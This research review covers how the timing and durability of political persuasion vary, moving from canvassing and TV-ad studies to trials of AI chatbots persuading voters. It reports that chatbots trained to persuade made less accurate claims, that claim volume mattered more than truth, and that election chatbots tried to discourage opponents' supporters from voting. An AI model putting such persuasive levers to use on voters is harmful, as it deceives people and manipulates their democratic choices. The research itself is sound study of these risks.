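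The studies also measured somewhat different things. In Texas, the "later" measurement was taken in January, only a week after the advertisements and about ten months before the general election. The late Texas figure comes from the autumn advertising, which the campaign randomised in only two media markets. Kalla and Broockman estimated its effect from how polls moved as advertising grew at different rates across the state. The late Ohio figure is not from a randomised experiment either. In Washington, the election was on 3 November 2015, so the "early" canvass in mid-September fell within the two months that count as late elsewhere.

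The comparison leaves out another Working America canvass, in Ohio in early June 2016, five months before the vote. Its immediate effect in the Senate race was about half a point, with a standard error of 3 points. This estimate is too imprecise to refute the pattern, but it shows that early contact doesn't reliably persuade people.

### Why late contact might fail

Like Coppock, Kalla and Broockman distinguish between new facts and new emphasis. They argue that by the last weeks, the news has given voters most of the relevant facts, and voters have kept the ones they care about. Voters have also heard both sides, so emphasising one consideration over another has less effect. Most people then follow the party cue, since fewer Americans than before hold views that conflict with their party's.

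The party label was on the Ohio ballot all along, so it cannot by itself explain the change between August and October, but voters had heard more by October. In August, the Ohio canvassers discussed two contests at the same doors, so the effects can be compared. Support for the Democratic Senate candidate rose by about 6 points, while support for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump hardly moved. Voters had presumably already heard far more about Clinton and Trump.

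A simpler explanation is saturation. One more letter may achieve nothing when a voter has already had a hundred, even if the hundred together had an effect. Kalla and Broockman reply that contact does work in primaries and ballot measures, where campaigns also compete hard, and that few voters in their study had received other doorstep visits. The second point relies on an election-day survey in which 26 per cent of people recalled any contact in person, against 92 per cent who recalled television advertisements. But only 38 per cent of the 718 respondents whom Working America had canvassed recalled contact in person, so other canvassers may also have visited more of these voters than the survey suggests. Even if doorstep visits were rare, voters could still have been saturated if television had already made the same arguments.

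### Contests without a party label

Kalla and Broockman expected late contact to work where voters can't rely on party labels, and they found clear average effects in primaries and ballot measures. The 11-point gain in Philadelphia was nearly three times the average for other primaries, which puts that average at about 4 points. Some of the gain may last, because the Philadelphia estimate was still 9 points in the final week of the campaign, more than a month after the visits. However, that estimate's margin of error included zero.

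The best test came from North Carolina in the autumn of 2016. Canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about two other contests, for governor and for a seat on the state Supreme Court. The court election was non-partisan, so the ballot showed no party labels. The conversations had no detectable effect on the presidential or Senate vote, but the leaflet raised support for the recommended judge by about 9 points, with a standard error of 4. Since the voters, the canvassers and the weeks were the same, differences between campaigns can't explain the result. (People often answered the survey at home, perhaps with the leaflet in front of them, so the effect in a polling booth may have been smaller.)

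These results matter for AI because many persuasion experiments with chatbots ask about policies, which makes them closer to ballot measures than to contests between a Democrat and a Republican. However, all the earlier experiments on primaries and ballot measures took place close to the vote, so nobody knows whether the effects of early contact fade as much in those votes as in general elections.

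### Finding the voters who can still move

Late contact also worked in a few general-election campaigns that put unusual effort into choosing whom to contact. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who supported abortion rights. Many of them didn't know that the Republican senator often disagreed with them. The letters corrected this and moved the vote by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. Few campaigns could repeat this, because the opponent would need to hold an unpopular position that many voters didn't know about, and most voters don't answer surveys.

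Working America used experiments instead. Its North Carolina leaflet attacked the Republican governor for a law that barred transgender people from using public bathrooms that matched their gender identity. To the group's surprise, Black voters seemed to respond well and white voters badly, so it dropped many white voters from its list. In Ohio, it used its first experiment to pick the voters who seemed easiest to persuade, and its later canvass raised Clinton's support by 2.75 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2.

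*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a short guide for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman, is more encouraging. It reports that using experiments to choose which voters to canvass gained 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. The 5.6 figure is about twice the Ohio estimate of 2.75 points, perhaps because it counts a voter who switches sides as two votes. The guide's estimates are also less secure than the experimental ones. After the canvassing group changed its list, the researchers compared opinion trends among people whom canvassers had and hadn't reached, and those people may have differed in other ways. Kalla and Broockman warn that, with so many estimates in the study, these successes could be flukes.

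Canvassing did not reliably persuade independents either. Among people who neither identified with nor leaned towards a party, the average effect across the canvassing studies was 4.3 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 14.0. Including those who leaned towards a party brought the average to about zero.

### Advertising that seems to move votes

Other researchers have found that advertising in the last weeks does change results. Hill and colleagues estimated that a two-to-one advantage in last-day advertising was worth about a third of a point in 2000. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, have stronger evidence from the borders between television markets. Campaigns buy most advertising for a whole market, so two similar counties on either side of a border can see very different amounts. Fayette County in Illinois belongs to the St. Louis market,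 which also serves Missouri, where the 2008 race was close. Stations in that market aired thousands of presidential ads in the last 60 days of the campaign, while those in the market serving neighbouring Shelby County aired fewer than twenty.

Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighbouring counties like these in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. When the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin grew by about half a point, or a quarter of a point of vote share. Advertising had almost no effect on total turnout. Their method assumes that neighbouring counties don't differ in other ways that affect both advertising and votes. Their checks support this assumption, since differences in income, population and other characteristics did not predict which side of a border saw more ads, and future advertising was not associated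 with past votes.

The field experiments were much too small to detect an effect of a quarter of a point. A confidence interval of a quarter of a point either side would require about 300,000 people per group. For mail, television and other impersonal contact within two months of a general election, Kalla and Broockman's average effect is 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.83. The units vary between studies, but an effect of the size Spenkuch and Toniatti found is well within that interval. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to treat an effect of a quarter of a point as zero.

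Campaign advertising close to election day can win votes. In 2008, the average voting-age citizen saw about 45 ads for Barack Obama and 30 for John McCain in the last 60 days. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that cutting Obama's total to match McCain's would have narrowed the gap between them by more than half a million votes. That would not have changed the winner in 2008, but a similar shift could in a closer year. They estimate that each vote gained cost about $170.

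### Persuaded, or just more likely to vote?

Spenkuch and Toniatti found that these ads changed who turned out, but they don't think the ads changed many minds. They used registration records to compare party supporters living within a few kilometres of a market border. On the side with fewer pro-Democratic ads, registered Democrats were five to six percentage points less likely to vote than registered Republicans. On the other side, where people saw about 20 more ads favouring the Democrat, the gap was almost two points smaller.

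By their arithmetic, turnout could account for the whole effect. Ten extra ads per person narrowed the turnout gap by about 0.8 points. If 80 per cent of party supporters vote for their own side and 20 per cent for the other, each extra point of turnout adds 0.6 points to the margin among those supporters. With each party making up about a third of adults, the gain is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.16 points, compared with the 0.165 they estimated from county results. An ad can get a supporter to vote without changing an opinion, so this explanation would fit with Kalla and Broockman's finding that late contact rarely changes candidate choice, and with the rapid decay in the Texas experiment.

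Another large study points the other way. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports on research by Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a co-author into television advertising from 2000 to 2018. They analyzed more than 4,500 races, also compared counties across television market borders, and found that ads worked mainly by changing how voters saw the candidates. An ad for governor, the Senate or the House had two to four times the effect of a presidential ad, and an ad for a lower statewide office, such as attorney general, had 10 to 19 times the effect. If ads mainly brought one party's supporters to the polls, they should have helped all of that party's candidates on the same ballot. The researchers found no sign of this in the border counties, where a party's advertising advantage also was not associated with higher turnout among its supporters.

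The two studies use similar borders but give different explanations for why the ads work. Spenkuch and Toniatti followed individual voters living close to a border in presidential years, while the later study used county totals and more kinds of election. Neither difference clearly shows which explanation is right. Both studies found a small effect in presidential races. In the later study, even a swing from an exceptionally large Republican advertising advantage to an exceptionally large Democratic one moved the presidential vote by only about half a point, compared with about 1.4 points for governor and 1.6 for attorney general.

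### How much voters already know

Those races for governor and attorney general have party labels, and television still moved more votes there, so party cues are only part of the explanation. Voters also know less about these candidates. In surveys the study used, nearly everybody could rate the presidential candidates, but 20 to 40 per cent could not rate House or Senate candidates.

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested this idea during the 2020 presidential election. Voters might resist persuasion because they are loyal to their party, or because they already know enough that each new fact adds little. In the first case they should ignore new information about either candidate, and in the second they should respond more to facts about the candidate they know less about. In four survey experiments with 113,742 participants and 291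 messages, voters were easier to persuade with information about the less familiar candidate. This supports the second half of Kalla and Broockman's earlier explanation, that late messages fail because they repeat what voters have already learned. It also suggests that a late message might succeed if, for instance, a candidate is obscure or a damaging fact emerges in the last week.

The advertisements that campaigns tested before airing them fit the same pattern. Hewitt and colleagues found that their average immediate effect was 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Decay curves for the 2000 race suggest that between 27 and 61 per cent of a presidential ad's effect survives for a week, which would reduce 0.8 points to between 0.2 and 0.5. A field experiment with interviews a week later would probably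 not detect an effect that small.

Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, expect the figure for real elections to be even lower and consider large persuasive effects very unlikely. They argue that such experiments isolate an ad from the noise of a real campaign, or take place before voters' party loyalties are fully active.

Fifty-nine experiments on presidential ads in 2016 provide some evidence against the claim that persuasion gets harder as an election approaches. According to a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab, a group that advises climate campaigners, the experiments included about 34,000 participants over the course of the campaign, examined timing among other features of the context, and found small effects throughout. If voters became harder to persuade, the early ads should have worked noticeably better. But both main candidates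 were already famous, so there was little room for effects to shrink. These experiments suggest that familiarity with the candidates matters more than the number of days left. The mail, Texas and Ohio comparisons suggest that the calendar matters too, perhaps because voters learn about less famous candidates as the vote approaches.

Differences in design explain most of the remaining gap between the field experiments and the television studies. The experiments usually measured the effect of one more contact on top of everything else a voter had seen, while the television studies measured the effect of dozens of ads over two months. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up to something that matters, and they suggest that a party could test this by campaigning in randomly chosen districts. Nearly all of their new evidence comes from 2016, and most of the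 earlier experiments involved Democratic or liberal groups. The American result may not hold where doorstep campaigning is unusual or party loyalties are weaker. In France, a canvass in the last weeks before the 2012 presidential election did win votes.

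## Who decides late, and whether they are easier to move

An average effect near zero in the last weeks of a campaign can hide a minority of voters who move a lot. Campaigners often assume these voters are late deciders. Many surveys show that late deciders exist, but it is much harder to establish whether a message moves them more than other voters.

### Two ways to count them

Pollsters usually ask people who have just voted when they made up their minds. In ABC News' *National Exit Poll* for the 2024 American election, 5,467 voters answered the question "When did you finally decide for whom to vote in the presidential election?" Eighty per cent had decided before September, 6 per cent decided in September, 5 per cent in October and 7 per cent in the last week. Seven per cent of everyone who voted is about 11 million people.

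The table lists this alongside other American figures. *Only 4 percent of voters said they decided between Trump and Biden* gives exit-poll results for 2016 and 2020 from the polling company Edison Research. Cygnal's *2024 Election Post Mortem and Exit Poll* (2024) is a survey by a Republican polling firm, and Political Wire's *Nearly One in Five Midterm Voters Decided Late* (2026) reports a poll by YouGov Blue, which works for Democratic and progressive clients.

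| Election | Survey | Decided in the last week | Decided since the start of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2016 | Exit poll | 13% | 37% |
| President, 2020 | Exit poll | 4% | 22% |
| President, 2024 | Exit poll | 7% | about 17% |
| President, 2024 | Cygnal | 9% | not reported |
| Midterms, 2026 | YouGov Blue | 17% | not reported |

The share of presidential voters who decided in the last week fell by two-thirds between 2016 and 2020, so no single figure holds for every election. The 2026 figure may be high because voters know less about candidates for Congress than about candidates for president. A change of pollster may also have raised it. Two surveys of the 2024 race differed by only 2 points, which suggests that the pollster does not explain the whole gap, but two surveys are limited evidence.

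The other method, which doesn't rely on memory, is to interview the same people before and after an election and compare how they said they would vote with how they say they voted. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, did this with surveys from 62 elections in ten countries. Some people gave their first interview two months before the vote and others only days before. If, for example, 70 per cent of those interviewed two months ahead later vote as they said they would, and 90 per cent of those interviewed on the last day do, then about 20 per cent of voters must have decided in between. The subtraction also removes people who misreport their vote, provided they are equally common in both groups. Le Pennec and Pons estimate that between 17 and 29 per cent of voters make up their minds in the last two months.

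The two methods can classify the same person differently. A woman might say in September that she will vote Democratic, have doubts in October and vote Democratic in November. She may tell an exit pollster that she decided in October, but the comparison counts her as settled because her two interviews match. A man who says in September that he will vote Republican and then votes Democratic is a late decider by the comparison, but the exit poll will miss him if he has convinced himself that he always preferred the Democrat. The word "finally" in the exit-poll question may also lead people who were leaning heavily one way to name the day their last doubts disappeared.

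Even a small share of late deciders can be large enough to matter. The 4 per cent in the 2020 exit poll amounted to more than six million voters, and Joe Biden won his three closest states by about 43,000 votes combined. The report on that poll nonetheless took the 4 per cent as a sign that the election had depended more on turnout than on the candidates' messages.

### Each voter has a different last day

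American states must send ballots to soldiers and citizens abroad at least 45 days before a federal election, and a few states open early voting to all voters in September. More than half of the people who voted in 2024 did so before election day. A persuasive message's effect on these voters has to last only until they hand in or mail their ballots.

The same message can have a much larger effect on someone who votes soon after seeing it. Suppose two voters see a presidential advertisement 14 days before election day, and one votes the next day while the other waits until election day. On the power curve that Hill and colleagues fitted to the 2000 race, about 65 per cent of the advertisement's effect remains when the early voter casts her ballot and about 19 per cent when the other voter does.

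Early voting also raises the share of undecided people among those who have yet to vote. If 60 of every 100 voters cast their ballots before the last week, 40 remain. If the 7 who decide in that week are all among those 40, more than one in six of the remaining voters is still deciding. The actual share is probably somewhat lower, because some people decide and vote early within the same week. A campaign that crosses early voters off its list, as American campaigns can do from public records, finds undecided people more easily as the election approaches.

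The remaining voters may also differ in party. Cygnal found that people who voted by post favoured Kamala Harris by 31 points, while those who voted early in person favoured Donald Trump by 6 points and election-day voters favoured him by 3. Messages sent in the last weekend of that campaign came too late for most postal voters.

Exit polls sort voters by the calendar date of their decision, so they miss some late deciders among early voters. Someone who made up her mind on 14 October and voted on 15 October appears as an October decider, three weeks ahead of the election, even though she decided the day before she voted. The number of voters who decide shortly before voting is therefore larger than the number who decide in the last week of the campaign, but exit polls don't show by how much.

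### What late deciders are like

Hill and colleagues, relying on a classic American study from 1960, expect late deciders to care less about politics, know less about it and have less education. They give this as one reason the effects of advertising fade so quickly, though the fading matters less if these people vote the day after seeing an ad.

Cygnal describes the 9 per cent who decided in the last week of the 2024 race as mostly men and overwhelmingly people without a college degree. In early exit-poll results that CBS News reported that year, last-week deciders were more likely to call themselves independents. Willocq (2019) reviews research on when people decide and notes that young citizens are more likely than older ones to choose late in the campaign. The review also discusses gender, political sophistication, disaffection with politics and strategic considerations.

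Strategic voters do not fit the traditional picture of late deciders as inattentive. In a contest with several parties, someone who follows politics closely may decide late because they are waiting for the last polls to see which candidates have a chance of winning.

Others wait because they have mixed feelings. *Campaign mixed-message flows and timing of vote decision* (2008) reports that conflicting campaign information delays the decisions of the voters who are most ambivalent about the candidates, even after controlling for demographics, political knowledge, interest and strength of party attachment. Such ambivalence seems uncommon in American presidential races. In the 2024 exit poll, 88 per cent of voters had a favourable opinion of only one of the two main candidates, 8 per cent of neither and 2 per cent of both.

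Campaigning also affects when people decide. During the 2008 presidential race, Americans with little interest in politics made up their minds earlier if they lived where campaigning was most intense. Location made no difference among the most interested. If this finding and the one about ambivalence both hold generally, heavy campaigning leads inattentive voters to decide early, while ambivalent voters decide last. Voters still undecided in a swing state's final week would then have already heard a great deal from both sides, and another argument would add little to what they know.

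*When voters decide*, McGregor's dissertation on Canadian elections, treats the time of decision as both a cause and an effect of political attitudes. People with strong, consistent views have less reason to wait, and how long someone waits may be connected with what they later think of the parties. So it is risky to treat "late decider" as a fixed type of person whom a campaign could find in a database.

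### Receiving a message and accepting it

Campaigners understandably consider late deciders easy to sway. These voters have no firm choice to defend, and many have no strong party loyalty. They probably also know less about the candidates, and voters respond more to information about a candidate they know less about. The effect of a message sent in the last few days has little time to fade before the election.

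The objection is that people who care little about politics rarely encounter political messages. Zaller's two-step account, set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), turns this into a formula, in which receiving a message means noticing and understanding it:

chance of changing = chance of receiving × chance of accepting, once received

People who pay close attention to politics receive most messages but accept few of those that conflict with their existing views, because they know enough to notice the conflict. Inattentive people accept much more of what they receive, but they receive little. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a quiet message, such as a leaflet, and a loud one, such as a scandal that dominates the news for a week.

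| Voter's attention to politics | Accepts, once received | Receives quiet message | Changed by quiet message | Receives loud message | Changed by loud message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Middling | 8% | 50% | 4.0% | 90% | 7.2% |
| Low | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 70% | 14.0% |

The least attentive voters are ten times as likely as the most attentive to accept a message they receive, yet the quiet message changes the minds of almost the same share of both groups. It has its largest effect on moderately attentive voters. The loud message reaches nearly everyone, so the least attentive voters change most. Whether inattentive late deciders are the easiest to persuade therefore depends on how many of them a message reaches.

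Survey experiments guarantee that participants pay attention to an argument, so they can show how readily undecided people accept it but not how many would have come across it outside the experiment. A voter who asks a chatbot how to vote is already paying attention, whereas a leaflet has to compete for it. Such requests may therefore be an exception to Zaller's rule that the people least interested in politics receive the least political information.

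### What surveys can and cannot test

Fournier, Nadeau and colleagues (2004), in *Time-of-voting decision and susceptibility to campaign effects*, compared Canadians who said they had decided how to vote during an election campaign (late deciders) with those who said they had decided before it. The late deciders' voting intentions responded to campaign events and news coverage, while the early deciders' did not. The study is the usual evidence that campaigns influence late deciders, and it counts against the idea that they are too inattentive for a campaign to reach.

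The comparison has a weakness because people reported their time of decision after the campaign had already affected them. Suppose 1,000 voters are all equally open to persuasion, and a televised debate changes the minds of 100 of them at random. Afterwards those 100 truthfully say they decided during the campaign, and the other 900 say they decided earlier. A researcher who splits the voters by these answers will find a very large debate effect among the campaign deciders and none among the rest, even though nobody was easier to persuade to begin with.

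This could exaggerate the difference, but it probably doesn't explain the whole Canadian result, because real voters do differ in how settled they are. Le Pennec and Pons, who measured intentions before the vote, also found no effect of 56 televised debates on how voters settled their choices, although many people were making up their minds at the time. They suggest that voters learn more from the steady flow of information from the news, activists and other citizens. People who are still deciding therefore don't necessarily respond to the most prominent message.

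News reports often point instead to how late deciders voted. In the 2024 exit poll, last-week deciders favoured Trump by 51 to 42, though voters who decided in October favoured Harris by 49 to 42. *Late deciders favor Republicans by 9-point margin in key Senate races* (Schroppe, 2026) reports a similar split in a poll released two days before the 2026 midterms, which showed Democrats with a strong lead among voters as a whole.

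Such splits are less informative than they look. About 380 people in the 2024 exit poll said they had decided in the last week, so Trump's 9-point lead among them has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and probably more, because exit pollsters interview people in clusters at selected polling places. If the lead was real, it added about 0.6 points (7 per cent of 9) to his national margin. The split also doesn't show why people chose as they did. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters bring their choices into line with their existing loyalties as an election approaches. A habitual Republican who tells pollsters in October that she is undecided, and then votes Republican, counts as a late decider even though she didn't need to be persuaded by any message.

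### What experiments can test

To test this properly, researchers would ask people how settled their choice was, randomly assign messages, and then compare the persuasive effect on undecided people with the effect on the rest. Sorting people beforehand avoids the circularity in the Canadian comparison. Field experiments of this kind need to be very large. If each group has 5,000 people and a tenth of them are undecided, the confidence interval for the effect on the undecided is about three times as wide as the interval for everyone. Estimating both effects with the same precision would require 50,000 people in each group for the undecided estimate.

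Kalla and Broockman came closest, by looking across their canvassing experiments for groups of voters who responded more than others. They found no clear evidence that any group was consistently easier to persuade across elections. They also did not find that contact works by bringing a party's own supporters back to it, as campaigners sometimes claim. Working America identified persuadable groups through its own experiments, but only in some elections, and it could not have predicted which voters these would be.

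This evidence doesn't show whether undecided voters are easier to move. Kalla and Broockman's closest estimate is for people with no party leaning, and it is too imprecise to show whether contact moved them. Those people also aren't necessarily undecided, since they may have chosen a candidate months before the election.

The small average effects don't rule out larger effects on undecided voters either. Kalla and Broockman's average for late personal contact was a little over half a point. If a tenth of the people contacted were undecided and only they moved, the effect among them would be nearly 6 points, or about 17 at the top of the confidence interval. Moving everyone by half a point would produce the same average, and the interval also allows for no effect on anybody. The experiments therefore exclude only very large effects on undecided voters, which few campaigners would expect from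 one conversation.

The clearest successes in general elections came with a different group. The voters who responded to the Oregon letters about abortion rights were what Kalla and Broockman call cross-pressured, meaning that their views on an issue conflict with the candidate or party they would otherwise support. Many of them may already have made a choice. A cross-pressured voter who lacks an important fact can be easier to move than an undecided voter who already knows the relevant facts, and asking people when they decided would not tell these voters apart.

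## How much AI persuasion remains after weeks and months

A chatbot can give a voter dozens of facts in a few minutes and choose them in response to what the voter says, so it might do well with cross-pressured voters and others who lack an important piece of information. Several large trials have tested how far such conversations move people, and some of the researchers followed up with participants between one week and ten months later. The immediate effects were larger than those of most campaign advertisements. Most of the effect usually disappeared within a month or so, but a small part seems able to last for most of a year.

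### Three elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans during the 2024 presidential race. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump) and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The chatbot could search the web, and its instructions included what the participant had written.

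These conversations took place in late August and early September, about two months before the vote, which is on the border between what Kalla and Broockman call early and late contact. The team ran similar trials before the Canadian election of 28 April 2025 and the first round of the Polish presidential election on 18 May 2025. The Canadian conversations happened at most seven weeks before the vote, because the survey listed Mark Carney as Liberal leader, a post he took on 9 March. Some of the Polish conversations probably took place in the last few weeks before the vote, because one chatbot message mentions a housing controversy about Karol Nawrocki that broke out then.

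The table shows how many more people, in percentage points, said they would vote for a candidate after talking with a chatbot that supported that candidate than after talking with one that supported the rival. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot, which half the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles used.

| Election | Participants | Left-leaning candidate | Right-leaning candidate |
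|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris, 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) | Trump, 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney, 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | Poilievre, 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | Nawrocki, 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures overstate the effect of a single conversation. Nobody in the three election trials talked with a neutral chatbot, so each figure adds the effect of one chatbot to the effect of its rival. If the two were equally persuasive, one conversation shifted people by about half as much, or 1 to 1.5 points in the United States and 3 to 5 points in Canada and Poland. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives slightly higher estimates of 1.4 to 2.1 points in the United States and 5.0 to 7.2 in Canada. The American effect is only modestly larger than the 0.8 points that Hewitt and colleagues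 found for presidential ads in 2020.

News coverage has tended to count people who switched. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, 1 in 35 Americans who had not planned to vote for Trump changed their minds after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, and 1 in 21 switched to Harris after talking with the pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland, about 1 in 10 switched. Some people give a different answer when a survey asks them twice, so these counts are less reliable than comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

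The trials closest to the vote showed the largest effects, even though late campaign contact achieves little. In their replies to reviewers, published in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers suggest that new facts had less effect on Americans because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. This matches what Broockman and Kalla found about unfamiliar candidates in 2020. The explanation fits Carney and Nawrocki, who had never run for national office, better than it fits Pierre Poilievre, who had led his party since 2022 and gained about as much. The three countries also differ in their party systems and much else, so the trials can't rule out an effect of timing.

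The effects were even larger in Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs in the week before the 2024 election. Support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, depending on people's initial views. Late canvassing has also worked in ballot-measure campaigns.

The American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, while opponents' likelihood did not detectably fall. Nobody knows whether any of these shifts would have carried over to actual voting, because the researchers told participants about the persuasion before election day to avoid influencing real votes.

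### What was left after 41 days

About 84 per cent of the American participants answered a second survey roughly 41 days later, at the height of the campaign, so any effect that remained had lasted through both sides' advertising. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025), who reviewed the paper, report that about a third of the effect remained, the figure people usually quote.

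The estimate of how much persuasion lasts compares how far each person's rating had moved right after the conversation with how far it had moved at follow-up. On average, each point of immediate change was associated with 0.34 points of change 41 days later (interval 0.23 to 0.44). Assuming that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original view lowers the figure to 0.25.

This method can show persistence where there is none. Suppose a voter's real preference is always about 75, but she happens to choose 70 before the conversation, 75 afterwards and 75 again in October. Her preference didn't change, but the calculation would show a 5-point shift that lasted in full. Lin and colleagues adjust for each person's first rating, but this doesn't remove the problem, and the simulations they use to defend the method leave out this kind of random variation in the first two answers.

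Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up is safer. On that measure, 26 per cent of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In vote choice, the extra support for Harris was 3.0 points at follow-up, almost the same as on the first day, while the extra support for Trump had disappeared. Each of those estimates has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between them may be due to chance. A fair guess is that a quarter to a third of the effect survives a live presidential campaign, but the trial was too small to rule out zero.

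### Policy arguments on a much larger scale

The other major trial from December 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested arguments about British policy. According to Vargiu and Nai, nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 issues. The trial was not tied to an election, so the 36 to 42 per cent of the effect that remained after a month is better evidence of how persuasion lasts in a quiet period than at the end of a campaign.

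The researchers also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, making some models up to 50 per cent more persuasive. This suggests that a campaign or foreign government could build a persuasive chatbot without the largest model. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every technique could shift opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. But the settings that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

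### Why AI beats expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in Britain rated one of ten policy proposals, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured each effect against a non-political chat with an AI, which makes the figures easier to interpret than those from the three election trials.

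Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their own past conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

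The AI seems to have won mainly because it could deliver more information. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI's messages had to be as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

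Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjustment for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no detectable difference. The claims did not have to be true. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

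Other trials suggest that facts matter more than tailoring arguments to the person. In Canada, telling the chatbot not to use facts and evidence cut the shift towards Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. In Poland, a chatbot that made the same case to everyone was about as persuasive as one that tailored its arguments. An earlier experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear evidence that either tailoring or conversation worked better than a single generic message.

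Nobody has yet shown that the number of claims is what changes minds. Slowing the AI down changed its speed, word count and number of claims together, and a correlation among 13 group averages is usually much stronger than one among individuals. Even if the number of claims does matter, there are at least three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one fact a person cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as they could in a campaign. A volunteer with ready-made answers might close some of the gap with the AI.

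### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, half of them at least ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

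The AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans kept 5 per cent. The human figure is too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer, since its interval extends to about a quarter of the effect. The result does suggest that AI persuasion doesn't fade unusually fast. There was reason to expect it to fade faster than human persuasion, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last, and a reader facing 300 words at a time has little chance to think of counterarguments.

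The researchers also tested whether the AI could influence what people do. Participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus and found no detectable effect from either conversation. For persuasion about voting, the immediate result is most relevant to someone who fills in a postal ballot soon after the conversation, while the later result is closer to the situation of someone who has the conversation in June and votes in November.

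### Warmth and conspiracy beliefs

The rate of decay also seems to depend on what the conversation changes. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* measured 1,104 Democrats' warmth towards Republicans, and the gain faded especially fast. Right after a five-minute chat, Democrats whose chatbot had played a typical Republican were 9.8 points warmer on a 100-point scale than those whose chatbot had debated whether cats are better than dogs. A week later the difference was 1.0 point, or 11 per cent of the original, and not statistically significant. On a measure based on people's rank order, which copes better with the many ratings near zero, 21 per cent of the effect remained. The remaining warmth was mostly among the strongest partisans, though the researchers couldn't confirm that this group differed from the rest.

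The most durable result comes from an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later.

Supplying facts does not guarantee a lasting effect. Most of what set the Republican chatbot apart was information, in particular positions that Democrats did not expect a Republican to hold, yet its effect faded. People who give up a conspiracy theory may also hear little afterwards that would restore it, whereas Democrats hear reasons to dislike Republicans every day. A voter during an election campaign is probably more like the Democrats.

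### Who came back, and whether they were being polite

These long-term figures cover only people who answered a second survey, as about 69 per cent of participants did in the expert trial. If everyone else had lost the whole effect, the average after several months would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. People who had talked with an AI returned at the same rate as people who had talked with a human, though the kinds of people who returned may still have differed between the groups. The AI's lead remained after the researchers corrected for dropout. The American election trial and the warmth trial each lost about 16 per cent of their participants, with no sign that one group dropped out more than the other.

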